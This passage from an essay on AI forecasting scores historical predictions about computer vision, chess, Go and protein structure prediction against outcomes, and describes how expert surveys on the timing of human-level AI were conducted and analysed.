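|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking well-lit, unobstructed blocks | 1965–66 | about 0 | about 1 or less |
| Recognising blocks, wedges and pyramids | by February 1970 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Recognising balls and cylinders as well | after June 1973 (at MIT) | more than 6.9 | more than 46 |
| Matching estimated human error on ImageNet | February 2015 | 48.6 | 320 |
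| Human-like understanding of any scene | disputed | about 60 | about 400 |

The ratios of 320 and 400 shouldn't be counted in a forecasting record, because they divide the time needed for one problem by the time that Papert allowed for a different one. The popular story contains the same mistake. The ratios for recognising simple shapes are a fairer measure of the memo's forecast, and they are still bad. But they are hard to compare with the ratio of nearly 4 for Simon's chess prediction, because any serious delay to a plan of a few weeks produces a huge ratio.

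The column of years is more useful for estimating how long other problems will take, because it does not depend on what anyone predicted. Vision took from about four years to about sixty, depending on the end point. Anyone who cites it as an example of how long AI problems take should explain why they chose a particular figure.

### A bird in a photograph

The xkcd comic that retold the Minsky story, published on 24 September 2014, makes the opposite mistake in its main panel. A programmer is asked for an app that checks whether a photo was taken in a national park and whether it shows a bird. The programmer estimates a few hours for the first check and "a research team and five years" for the second. The caption is about how hard it can be to explain the difference between the easy and "the virtually impossible".

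Within weeks the photo-sharing site Flickr launched a page called PARK or BIRD, which did both. Flickr's engineers explained that they already had the technology, and that their vision team had been working for about a year on recognising more than 1,000 kinds of thing. Dividing that year by the five that the programmer asked for gives a ratio of 0.2. This is a fairer comparison than counting only the month or so after the cartoon, which would give a ratio below 0.02. Even 0.2 is a little low, because the team was building on other people's research. The programmer's line was also a joke, not a considered forecast. Neither the cartoonist nor Flickr gave an error rate, so we don't know how reliable a bird detector the programmer had in mind or how reliable Flickr's was.

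Flickr used a deep neural network, a program made of many layers that each compute something from the output of the layer below. The first layers respond to short lines and corners, later ones to shapes such as circles, then to eyes and beaks, and then to heads and wings. The last layer produces a short list of numbers that summarises the picture, and more than 1,000 separate yes-or-no classifiers, including one for birds, use that list as input. In 1966 Papert's team had to write a program for each property they thought would matter, whereas Flickr's network learned useful properties from millions of images. Training also adjusts all the layers together to reduce the final error, which helps with the problem Minsky and Papert had described of early stages passing on their mistakes.

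The available data and hardware had also changed. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, more than anyone could have collected before people put their pictures on the internet. Graphics processors, chips designed for video games, turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and AlexNet was trained on two of them in under a week.

Five years still sounded reasonable in 2014 because people who relied on the general reputation of computer vision would have known about fifty years of disappointment but little about the progress of the previous two years. AlexNet was two years old, and shortly before the comic appeared the winning ImageNet entry had cut the error rate to 6.7%. But these results were in competition tables and conference papers, and companies were only starting to build them into products the public could try. Flickr, for example, was just beginning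 to use its network to improve photo search.

Specialists could disagree too, because they had different end points in mind. Turk was answering a message sent to a computer vision group's mailing list in July 2016, more than a year after the Microsoft result. Its writer said that thousands of people were still working to solve object recognition. On the comic's tenth anniversary, Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called the bird check "trivially easy" and listed several freely available tools that would do it.

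### Two hostile judges

A forecaster can test an end point before using it by imagining two people, one who bets that the problem will be solved by the date and one who bets that it won't. The end point passes if they could agree on who won using only the text of the forecast.

Judges would be unable to agree on whether "a significant part of a visual system" had been built. Papert's goal for July is much easier to judge because it lists the objects and the conditions, but judges would still disagree about whether it had been met. "Analysis" of a scene might mean naming the objects or only outlining them, and Papert did not say how many scenes the programs had to get right.

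In their 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert tried to do better, with "milestone tests" meant to make their goals as unambiguous as possible. In one test, a person tells a computer with a camera and mechanical hands that a diode on a circuit board is probably defective, describes roughly where it is, and asks the computer to replace it if necessary. The instruction is in ordinary English, the computer has no diagram of the board, and the board has no special markings. Minsky and Papert wrote that they would be surprised if any of their milestones took as much as three years. No laboratory had built such a machine by 1976, and both judges would have had to agree on that. The judges might still have disagreed about a machine that managed the repair once in ten attempts.

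The ImageNet competition passes this test because the categories, the five guesses allowed per image and the scoring rule were all fixed in advance. A forecast of "human level" on ImageNet passes only if it also names the human score to beat. Papert's forecast would have passed if he had written that by 31 August a program would correctly name the object in at least 90 of 100 new pictures, each showing a single ball, brick or cylinder on a plain background. Both judges could then count the correct answers and reach the same verdict.

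However, a clear end point may not be the one that matters. More than a tenth of the ImageNet categories are dog breeds, which few people need a computer to tell apart, and a classifier that beats the human score can still fail on a picture altered to fool it. A forecaster who cares about general vision can write several end points that pass the test, from blocks to crowded streets, and give a separate date for each. It is best to decide at the same time which would be good enough, because after a partial success the forecaster will be tempted to choose the one that has just been met.

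## Extrapolating a measured trend: chess and Go

Two hostile judges would have had little trouble agreeing on whether a computer had beaten the world chess champion in a match. Chess also has a scale, the Elo rating, that measures how far a program is from the champion's level, so a forecaster can plot past progress and extend the line. The Elo system calculates ratings from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they meet. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a point, whether the ratings are 1400 and 1200 or 2800 and 2600.

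Extrapolating the trend is only worthwhile if a point gained late means about the same as a point gained early, and if whatever produced the past progress is likely to continue.

### Bets and forecasts about chess

In 1968, a few months after Simon and Newell's deadline passed, the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet McCarthy and Michie £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. The stake was more than half a year's salary, Levy recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7. He then won another bet covering five more years.

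In 1973, in a passage that PaperBackSwap reproduces, Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. That was about right, since the machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. His other forecasts from this period were less successful. He thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before 2000. The program HiTech passed 2400, the rating required for that title, in 1988.

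Specialists kept disagreeing about computer chess almost until a computer beat the world champion. In 1981 Ken Thompson, who designed the chess machine Belle, thought that fast searching might have hit a "brick wall" (mclure, 1981, *John McCarthy and computer chess*). Belle reached master level two years later. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a 1984 panel could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human. In February 1990, Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer would be champion within four years. His prediction has an error ratio of 1.8.

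Other forecasters extended the trend instead. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) extrapolated the ratings of earlier programs. He later recalled that his projection was 1997, though a 1993 discussion of the article gives 1994 for at least one of its projections. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the best human players by 2000. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the best programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly extrapolated to 1997, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out. That was only two years ahead, so it is a weaker test than a forecast from the 1970s would have been.

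### Working the extrapolation

We can make such a forecast from the ratings of the time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a graph by Moravec to rate a 1957 program at about 800. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, rates the best programs of August 1974 just above 1600. Programs had therefore gained about 800 points in 17 years, or 47 points a year. Bobby Fischer's rating was 2780 when he retired, so programs needed another 1,180 points to match him. At 47 points a year, that would take 25 years, until late 1999. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, after 23 years rather than the forecast 25, which gives an error ratio of 0.9.

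Belle's rating of 2203 in September 1983 gives two more forecasts, depending on where the line starts.

| Ratings used | Points gained per year | Forecast | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 and 1974 | 47 | 1999 | 0.9 |
| 1957 and 1983 | 54 | 1994 | 1.3 |
| 1974 and 1983 | 66 | 1992 | 1.6 |

The 1974 forecast is the most accurate, but partly by luck. AI Impacts could not find where Moravec got the figure of 800, and if the first program had really been rated 1000, the same calculation would have given 2008. The later ratings are also uncertain, because programs played so few people. Levy estimated Chess 4.7's strength at about 1850 in 1978. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan later estimated it at 2120, plus or minus 490, from the quality of its moves. Still, the forecasts in the table all fall within about five years of the result, while expert opinion ranged from a few years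 to never.

People could also check what caused the trend. Chess programs searched through possible moves and replies to a certain depth. According to Regan, each extra move of depth multiplied the work by about six, even when the program skipped lines of play that could not affect its choice. Thompson's experiments with Belle found that each extra move added about 200 rating points. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes just under four years, so faster hardware alone should add about 50 points a year, which is close to the rates in the table.

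Levy was pessimistic in 1973 because of the "lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades". He may have been right about the concepts, but programs did not need many new ones to improve. An expert who knows a program's weaknesses can easily overlook how much it will improve by doing the same thing faster.

This explanation had limits, because later experiments found smaller gains from searching more than about seven moves deep. In 1990, two groups made opposite predictions about deeper search. Hans Berliner's group, which had built HiTech, wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which had built Deep Thought and went on to build Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 for a machine searching 14 or 15 moves deep. Regan places the outcome between the two. A chart by Moravec puts Deep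 Blue's rating at only 2700 to 2750.

IBM's own schedule was too optimistic. Chabris writes in *The Last Human Champion?* that early plans called for a machine with 1,000 chess processors by 1992, which was too much for a team of three. The machine that lost to Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996 had about 200 processors and had taken almost 25 person-years of work at IBM. Even just before the match, some experts expected the machine to win 4–2 and others expected Kasparov to win every game.

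Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch by 3½ to 2½, but that doesn't show it was the stronger player. If half the games are drawn, a player rated 100 points lower wins a six-game match about 9% of the time. AI Impacts found that the highest machine rating did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. If 2006 is the end point, the forecast made from the 1974 ratings was too early, with a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 1.25.

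### The forecasts about Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The weaker player may start with several extra stones on the board, called a handicap. Each step in amateur rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. Ranks rise through the kyu grades to 1-kyu, then continue from 1-dan upwards.

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why the same approach would fail at Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, but a Go player has about 200. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would take a year and a half to choose one move if it searched 14 moves ahead. Even then, it could not tell which of the resulting positions was best, because Go has no equivalent of counting the pieces. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go but was not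 a Go programmer, said that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans, "maybe even longer". This became the best-known forecast about Go.

Players of an online betting game called the Foresight Exchange made a much better forecast at almost the same time. Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that they gave a computer about a 60% chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that a computer was unlikely to become champion soon.

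Also in 1997, the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur level. John Tromp, a computer scientist who played at about that level, thought the answers too optimistic. He bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. In December 2010 he won 4–0 against a program called Many Faces of Go, but in January 2012 he lost a rematch 3–1 to another program, Zen. Tromp may have needed some luck to win the bet. According to computer-go.info, Zen's rank in 2009 implied that it should be able to beat him, but its author did not enter it in the 2010 match.

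Forecasts of when a program would beat the best human players were less accurate. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. The table gives an error ratio for each match.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time predicted | Ratio, October 2015 | Ratio, March 2016 |
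|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | July 1997 | 100 years or more | 0.18 or less | 0.19 or less |
| David Levy | from about 1994 | until about 2035 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | October 2007 | within 10 years | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rémi Coulom | May 2014 | "maybe ten years" | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the two or three best Go programs, and was answering *Wired*'s question about when a machine would win without a handicap. He added that he didn't like to make predictions. His ratio is as bad as Hut's, but his date was only about eight years too late, compared with more than eighty for Hut. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the victory over Fan, said experts had predicted it would take at least ten more years. Google had an obvious reason to emphasise that prediction, but Coulom's answer supports the claim.

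Hsu's forecast was the closest of the four, but he was wrong about the method. He thought a machine could win by the kind of search Deep Blue had used. His gut feeling, quoted by prostoalex in the Slashdot post *Cracking Go*, was that a trillion positions per second would be enough. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. A forecaster may therefore deserve less credit for an accurate date than the error ratio suggests.

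### Two new methods

For years, the best Go programs used methods that gained little from faster computers. This changed in 2006, when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a version of Monte Carlo tree search. Coulom and a French team were developing the method at about the same time. A program using this method plays thousands of partly random games from the current position to the end and records who wins each. It plays more games from the moves that have won most often, while still trying the others occasionally, and eventually chooses a move that has done well. The program doesn't have to judge unfinished positions, because a finished game is easy to score. With more computing power, it can play more games and get better estimates of how good each move is. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists the program Zen's rank on a popular Go server as 1-dan in 2009 and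 5-dan in 2012.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added deep neural networks. DeepMind trained one network to predict strong human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from their games. It then improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Self-play games also supplied the training data for a second network, which estimated the chance of winning from any position. The first network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the second helped evaluate the resulting positions. Levy had expected slow progress because Go masters talk about "better shape" but can't explain it to a programmer. DeepMind didn't need that explanation because the networks learned from examples.

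DeepMind also had far more people and computing power. Zen and Crazy Stone were each mainly the work of one programmer, while DeepMind's paper in *Nature* on the 2015 version had 20 authors. That version used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors to play Fan. A smaller version, on a single machine with 48 processors and eight graphics processors, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The paper's Elo ratings were 1929 for Crazy Stone, 2890 for the single machine and 3140 for the large system. The extra hardware during play added about 250 points of the roughly 1,200-point gain over Crazy Stone. Most of the rest came from the new method, but developing it also depended on DeepMind's resources, because training took several weeks on 50 graphics processors.

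### Did the earlier trend predict AlphaGo?

Handicaps give a rough way to answer this. In August 2008 the French team's program, MoGo, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 Zen beat another with four. The handicap fell by five stones in 3.6 years, and at that pace programs would have needed none by early 2015. But programs then stopped improving on this measure. In 2013 Crazy Stone still had a four-stone handicap when it beat Yoshio Ishida, whom *Notch one more for computers* describes as a five-time Japanese champion. It had the same handicap against another leading professional in March 2014. A straight line through the 2008 and 2014 handicaps reaches zero in late 2018.

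These dates fall on either side of AlphaGo's wins, and both are much closer to them than Coulom's estimate of 2024. On this evidence, the trend roughly predicted the result. A forecaster using only the handicaps in May 2014 should have given a median of about 2017 or 2018.

There are good reasons to doubt this success. Each handicap comes from a single game, the professionals differed in strength, and I already knew that Monte Carlo search had worked when I chose to start the line in 2008.

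A forecaster in 2005 would have seen much slower progress in Go. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan had offered prizes since 1987 to programs that could beat trainee professionals. When its sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more, according to computer-go.info. Given that record, Levy's date of 2035 looks reasonable.

The disagreement is about whether the line measures how far one method can go or how fast the whole field improves, including its discoveries. On the first reading, Monte Carlo search had stalled at four stones, and nothing in the data implied that a better method was about to arrive. On the second, a new method after a pause is part of the trend. Chess supports the second reading, since many separate improvements added up to a fairly steady line. Go had only two large jumps, which is too few to show a steady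 rate of discovery. The handicap record justified expecting a win within several years, but with wide uncertainty about the date.

### When a trend misleads

A new method can make the old rate irrelevant, as Monte Carlo search did in Go in 2006. This happens more often in some problems than in others. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of earlier progress. Even so, a program built on better ideas could have beaten Kasparov sooner. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a chess program from 2020 would play at Kasparov's level on a personal computer sold in 1994.

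A sudden rise in spending has a similar effect. The Go trend before 2015 came largely from the work of individuals and small university teams, so extending it meant assuming that no large company would take an interest. Levy admitted he had not allowed for DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go. A forecaster can at least ask who might join the effort and how much more they could spend than those already working on it.

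Ratings can also overstate how well a program plays. Developers often estimated a chess program's rating by playing it against a version of itself that searched less deeply, and Berliner's group warned that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gain. Ratings also reflect results against the usual opponents, not against someone looking for a weakness. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, and it won more than 97% of its games. It built a large ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups, and KataGo evaluated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

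## Learning from a regular blind test: protein structure prediction

Forecasters could plot progress in chess and Go because people already played those games competitively, but protein scientists had to build their own measure. Every two years since 1994, they have held a contest in which entrants all predict the same unpublished structures and independent judges score the results. The scores made precise forecasts possible, such as the year when the average on the hardest proteins would pass 85 out of 100, but hardly anybody made one. The best forecast on record allowed twice as much time as the field needed.

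### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and colleagues reported that an enzyme they had unfolded could refold into its working form on its own, so the information about its shape had to be in its amino acid sequence. Anfinsen set out the general principle in a 1973 article, after winning a Nobel Prize for the work.

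If the sequence determines the shape, a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence. This would be useful because sequences are easy to read, while finding a single structure in the laboratory takes months or years. But a program can't try every possible shape. *AI revolutions in biology* (2021) notes that this would take longer than the age of the universe even for a small piece of protein.

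In the early 1990s, several groups seemed to be making rapid progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that their methods did much worse in real use, and that some groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded by organising CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just found or are about to find, and release only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Judges compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing who made them.

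The main score, GDT (global distance test), runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. The score is the average of four percentages: the shares of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the GDT is 70.

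According to Lupas and colleagues, who helped to judge the 2020 contest, a score of about 20 is little better than random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Laboratory structures contain errors, so even an ideal method would rarely score 100. The organisers' report on the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), puts the practical limit at about 90.

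### The scores from 1994 to 2020

Many proteins have relatives whose structures scientists already know, and a team can start its prediction from one of those structures. The hardest targets have no such relative, so they are the best test of whether a method can predict a new structure.

| Contest | Best models of the hardest targets (approximate GDT) | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 20, essentially random | First blind test |
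| 2002 to 2016 | little overall progress, about 40 by the end | Co-evolution data, late in the period |
| 2018 | just over 60 | Neural networks that predict distances |
| 2020 | 85 | AlphaFold 2 |

During the long plateau, methods based on physics had some success with small proteins but failed on larger ones. Lupas and colleagues say the plateau ended in 2016, but AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, sees the first signs of progress in 2014. The difficulty of the targets varies from year to year, so a difference of one contest is not surprising.

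The new information came from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller, so the two tend to change together across related species. Pairs that change together are likely to be close in the folded shape. For years this method gave poor results, because two amino acids can also change together without touching. Around 2010 researchers began to analyse all the pairs at once, which separated direct contacts from indirect links much better, and neural networks later improved on this. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) reports that the best entrant's precision in predicting contacts between distant parts of the chain rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018.

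That measure helps to explain the gains of 2018, but it would have been a poor guide to those of 2020. The best precision was almost unchanged in 2020, at 75.1%, although the predicted structures improved more that year than ever before.

DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, first entered in 2018. Its program AlphaFold estimated the probability of each possible distance between every pair of amino acids, then adjusted the chain to fit those estimates. It won, but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. DeepMind redesigned the system for 2020. AlphaFold 2 used a single network, trained as a whole, to predict a finished structure from a set of related sequences. The network refined its output by feeding it back in several times.

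AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 over all targets, and other teams beat it on only four. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone as 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

The results were so good that one judge, Nick Grishin, said the team was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's group could check for cheating with a protein from a heat-loving microbe, because its structure was still unknown and so could not have been leaked. The group had measurements of the protein but had failed for almost ten years to turn them into a structure. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, the group solved the structure easily.

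### What people had forecast

Few people had predicted when any of this would happen. After the 1996 contest, one organiser told *The New York Times* that the results were encouraging but "still a very long way from anything that could be useful". A judge joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". In December 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a $100 million project to build a computer for studying protein folding. The schedule of about five years was for building the computer, not for solving the problem.

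In *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?*, Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2007) gave no date and argued that the central problems had already been solved. At the time, web servers could often predict the structures of small proteins to within 2 to 6 ångströms. This was far better than anyone had expected in the 1980s, when the problem "looked impossible", but they listed predicting large proteins and routinely keeping errors below 3 ångströms as remaining challenges. Their optimism depended on an easier standard for solving the problem than the one AlphaFold 2 met in 2020.

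Other expectations are too vague to score. *AI revolutions in biology* says that most people in the field had not expected a solution in their lifetimes, but it was written after the event and does not say when they held this view. CASP's organisers made one clear prediction about method. In 2008 they added a category for refining rough models because they assumed that reaching atomic accuracy would require simulating physical forces. Kryshtafovych and colleagues now think this assumption was wrong.

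The best forecast with a date is by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018. Just after that contest, he wrote that if the trend continued, "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", programs would get the overall shape right well enough to call the problem solved. The end point was an average GDT of about 85. AlphaFold 2 reached roughly that level on the hardest targets in two years, so the error ratio is 0.5.

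AlQuraishi had warned that the trend might not continue without new ideas, partly because laboratories were not producing new structures at an increasing rate. He also suspected that people had left the conference a bit too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. These were sensible reasons to expect slower progress, but progress did not slow.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi added that in 2018 he had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets to take another ten years. About two-thirds of targets passed 90 in 2020, after two years rather than ten, a ratio of 0.2. This is weaker evidence, because he published the expectation only once he knew the result. Even his published forecast changed when he restated it. The 2020 post gives it as a median between 70 and 90 by 2022 and omits the condition that the trend continue.

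Extending the two most recent scores would have given the same forecast as AlQuraishi's four years. A line through 40 in 2016 and 60 in 2018 reaches 85 in the middle of 2021, so the 2022 contest would have been the first to show it. If the line starts in 2002 instead, also at about 40, it does not reach 85 until 2038. The shorter line is better because the recent gains had a known cause, but it rests on only two points, and a forecaster who preferred more data would have done much worse.

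The contests are held every two years, which also limits how precisely we can score forecasts. A four-year forecast can have an error ratio of 0.5 or 1, but nothing in between, even if a laboratory reaches the goal after three years.

CASP could have produced a much better record of forecasts with almost no extra work. About a hundred groups enter each contest. If the organisers had asked each group to predict the best score at the next one, there would now be well over a thousand forecasts by specialists, with the same end point and a known result. The scores are excellent evidence of how fast the field moved, but very weak evidence of how well its members could predict its progress.

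### Whether the problem is solved

At the end of the 2020 conference, Moult said that the problem was solved for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues agreed that it was solved for most proteins, provided the program can use databases of known sequences and structures. Some critics objected that AlphaFold 2 needs related sequences as well as the protein's own, and that it does not explain why proteins fold as they do. Lupas and colleagues call these objections semantic. That is fair if the aim is accurate structures, but researchers still can't generally derive a protein's shape from its sequence and the laws of physics.

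"Protein folding" also covers several problems. Besides the shape of a single chain, researchers want to predict how chains fit together in complexes, which shapes a moving protein switches between, and the path by which a chain folds. In 2020 AlQuraishi argued that complexes had become an engineering problem, meaning that specialists knew what to do even if it would take a lot of work. He was less sure about proteins with several shapes. He considered the folding path still a scientific problem, which might take "5 years, or 10, or 100".

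Later contests have mostly supported this division. Predictions of complexes improved greatly in 2022, but *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) says that progress seemed to have "stalled" in 2024.

- **Single proteins.** Accuracy barely changed from 2022, probably because most predictions were already as close to the laboratory structures as measurement error allows. No entry category had a target whose fold every team missed, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, call predicting the fold of a single protein unit "nearly solved".
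- **Complexes.** The best predictions had a median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for which parts of the chains touch. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially difficult, with poor results for three of eight.
- **Moving proteins and other molecules with several shapes.** Judges counted five partial successes among ten targets, but only one included an accurate structure for a shape that nobody had seen before.
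- **RNA.** Predictions were very poor when no similar structure was available, and neural networks did no better than older methods. Far fewer RNA structures exist to train them on.

CASP (2026) chose the categories for its 2026 contest to concentrate on these weaknesses. In its call for targets, it advised laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, can model it well. Favoring harder targets keeps the contest useful to researchers, but average scores from different years are no longer comparable as a result. A forecaster would need to follow one kind of target, such as antibody complexes, and check that it had not become harder.

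The Xinhua report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) says a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in 2026, including for single proteins and immune complexes. A first place shows that the team beat its competitors, but not how close its predictions were to the real structures.

### When to start the clock

Protein structure prediction took 59 years counting from Anfinsen's experiment, or 26 counting from the first CASP. The choice of end point changes the total much less than it did for computer vision. CASP's organisers say that programs first got the folds of most proteins right in 2018, two years before AlphaFold 2 rivalled laboratory accuracy.

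| Start of the clock | Years to the right fold for most proteins (2018) | Years to near-laboratory accuracy (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Anfinsen's experiment, 1961 | 57 | 59 |
| Anfinsen's general statement, 1973 | 45 | 47 |
| First CASP, 1994 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepMind's first contest, 2018 | 0 | 2 |

Counting from 1961 measures how long the problem lasted after scientists had good reason to think it had an answer, though for much of that time few people worked on it, few structures were known and computers were slow. Counting from 1994 measures how long an organised field with a shared test took to solve it. The shorter figure is a fair comparison for a problem that already has such a test, but it is too optimistic for one that doesn't, and some alignment problems may not have one. We can't tell how much CASP itself sped up the work, because there was no similar field without a contest to compare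 it with.

The two years counted from DeepMind's first contest are the least useful figure. DeepMind had started work before 2018, and it trained its network on roughly 100,000 different protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, largely at public expense. A company that joins a field without such data should not expect to finish as quickly.

The start date also changes forecasts that rely only on a problem's age. One crude rule gives an open problem an even chance of staying open for as long again as it already has. In 2018 that rule would have given a median of 2075 counting from Anfinsen's experiment and 2042 counting from the first CASP. Both were far too late, and the choice of start date alone accounts for the 33-year difference. Comparisons between problems therefore need the same kind of start date for all of them, including those that are still open.

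## Scoring many forecasts at once: databases, surveys and tournaments

CASP's organisers never asked entrants to predict the next contest's scores, but other people have collected many AI forecasts. A large collection can show whether forecasters tend to predict progress too early or too late, as long as it includes forgotten forecasts as well as famous ones.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

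Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assembled the first big collection, finding 257 predictions about AI in the literature since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. In 34 of the 95, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

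One explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the work sound important, but far enough away that nobody will be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The claim seems to be wrong, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

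Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet. It had a column for how each prediction was reached, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry in that column, "expert authority", seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition and not on a model or an argument. There were 62 such entries, exactly the number of "experts" in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

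Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. People working specifically on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups differed, but each contained few predictions. The clustering appeared in every group except the last.

All 15 of the predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 were wrong. This was inevitable. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so any prediction that had come due was too early, however skilled the forecaster. Predictions that were too late could not be scored until human-level AI arrived. The same bias can work in the other direction for recent forecasts, as we will see.

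### How the researcher surveys work

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions at the same time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 people answered. A second survey in 2022 had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, from October 2023, which covered six conferences and journals and had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted.

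The surveys asked about human-level AI and about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. There were 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Each respondent saw only a few tasks and gave three dated probabilities for each, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 30. The researchers fitted a gamma curve, which is smooth, starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates, to each set of three points. They then averaged the respondents' curves for each task and took the year at which the average reached 50%.

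Averaging the curves gives a different result from averaging the dates. Suppose one person's median is 10 years and another's is 50, and each thinks the chance per year is constant. The average of their medians is 30 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after about 20 years, because the first person's curve rises steeply at the start.

The wording of the question strongly affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years in which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both versions ask for the same probability curve, but in 2023 the median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years when respondents chose the years and 34 when they chose the probabilities. If such machines arrived after 17 years, the error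 ratio would be 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

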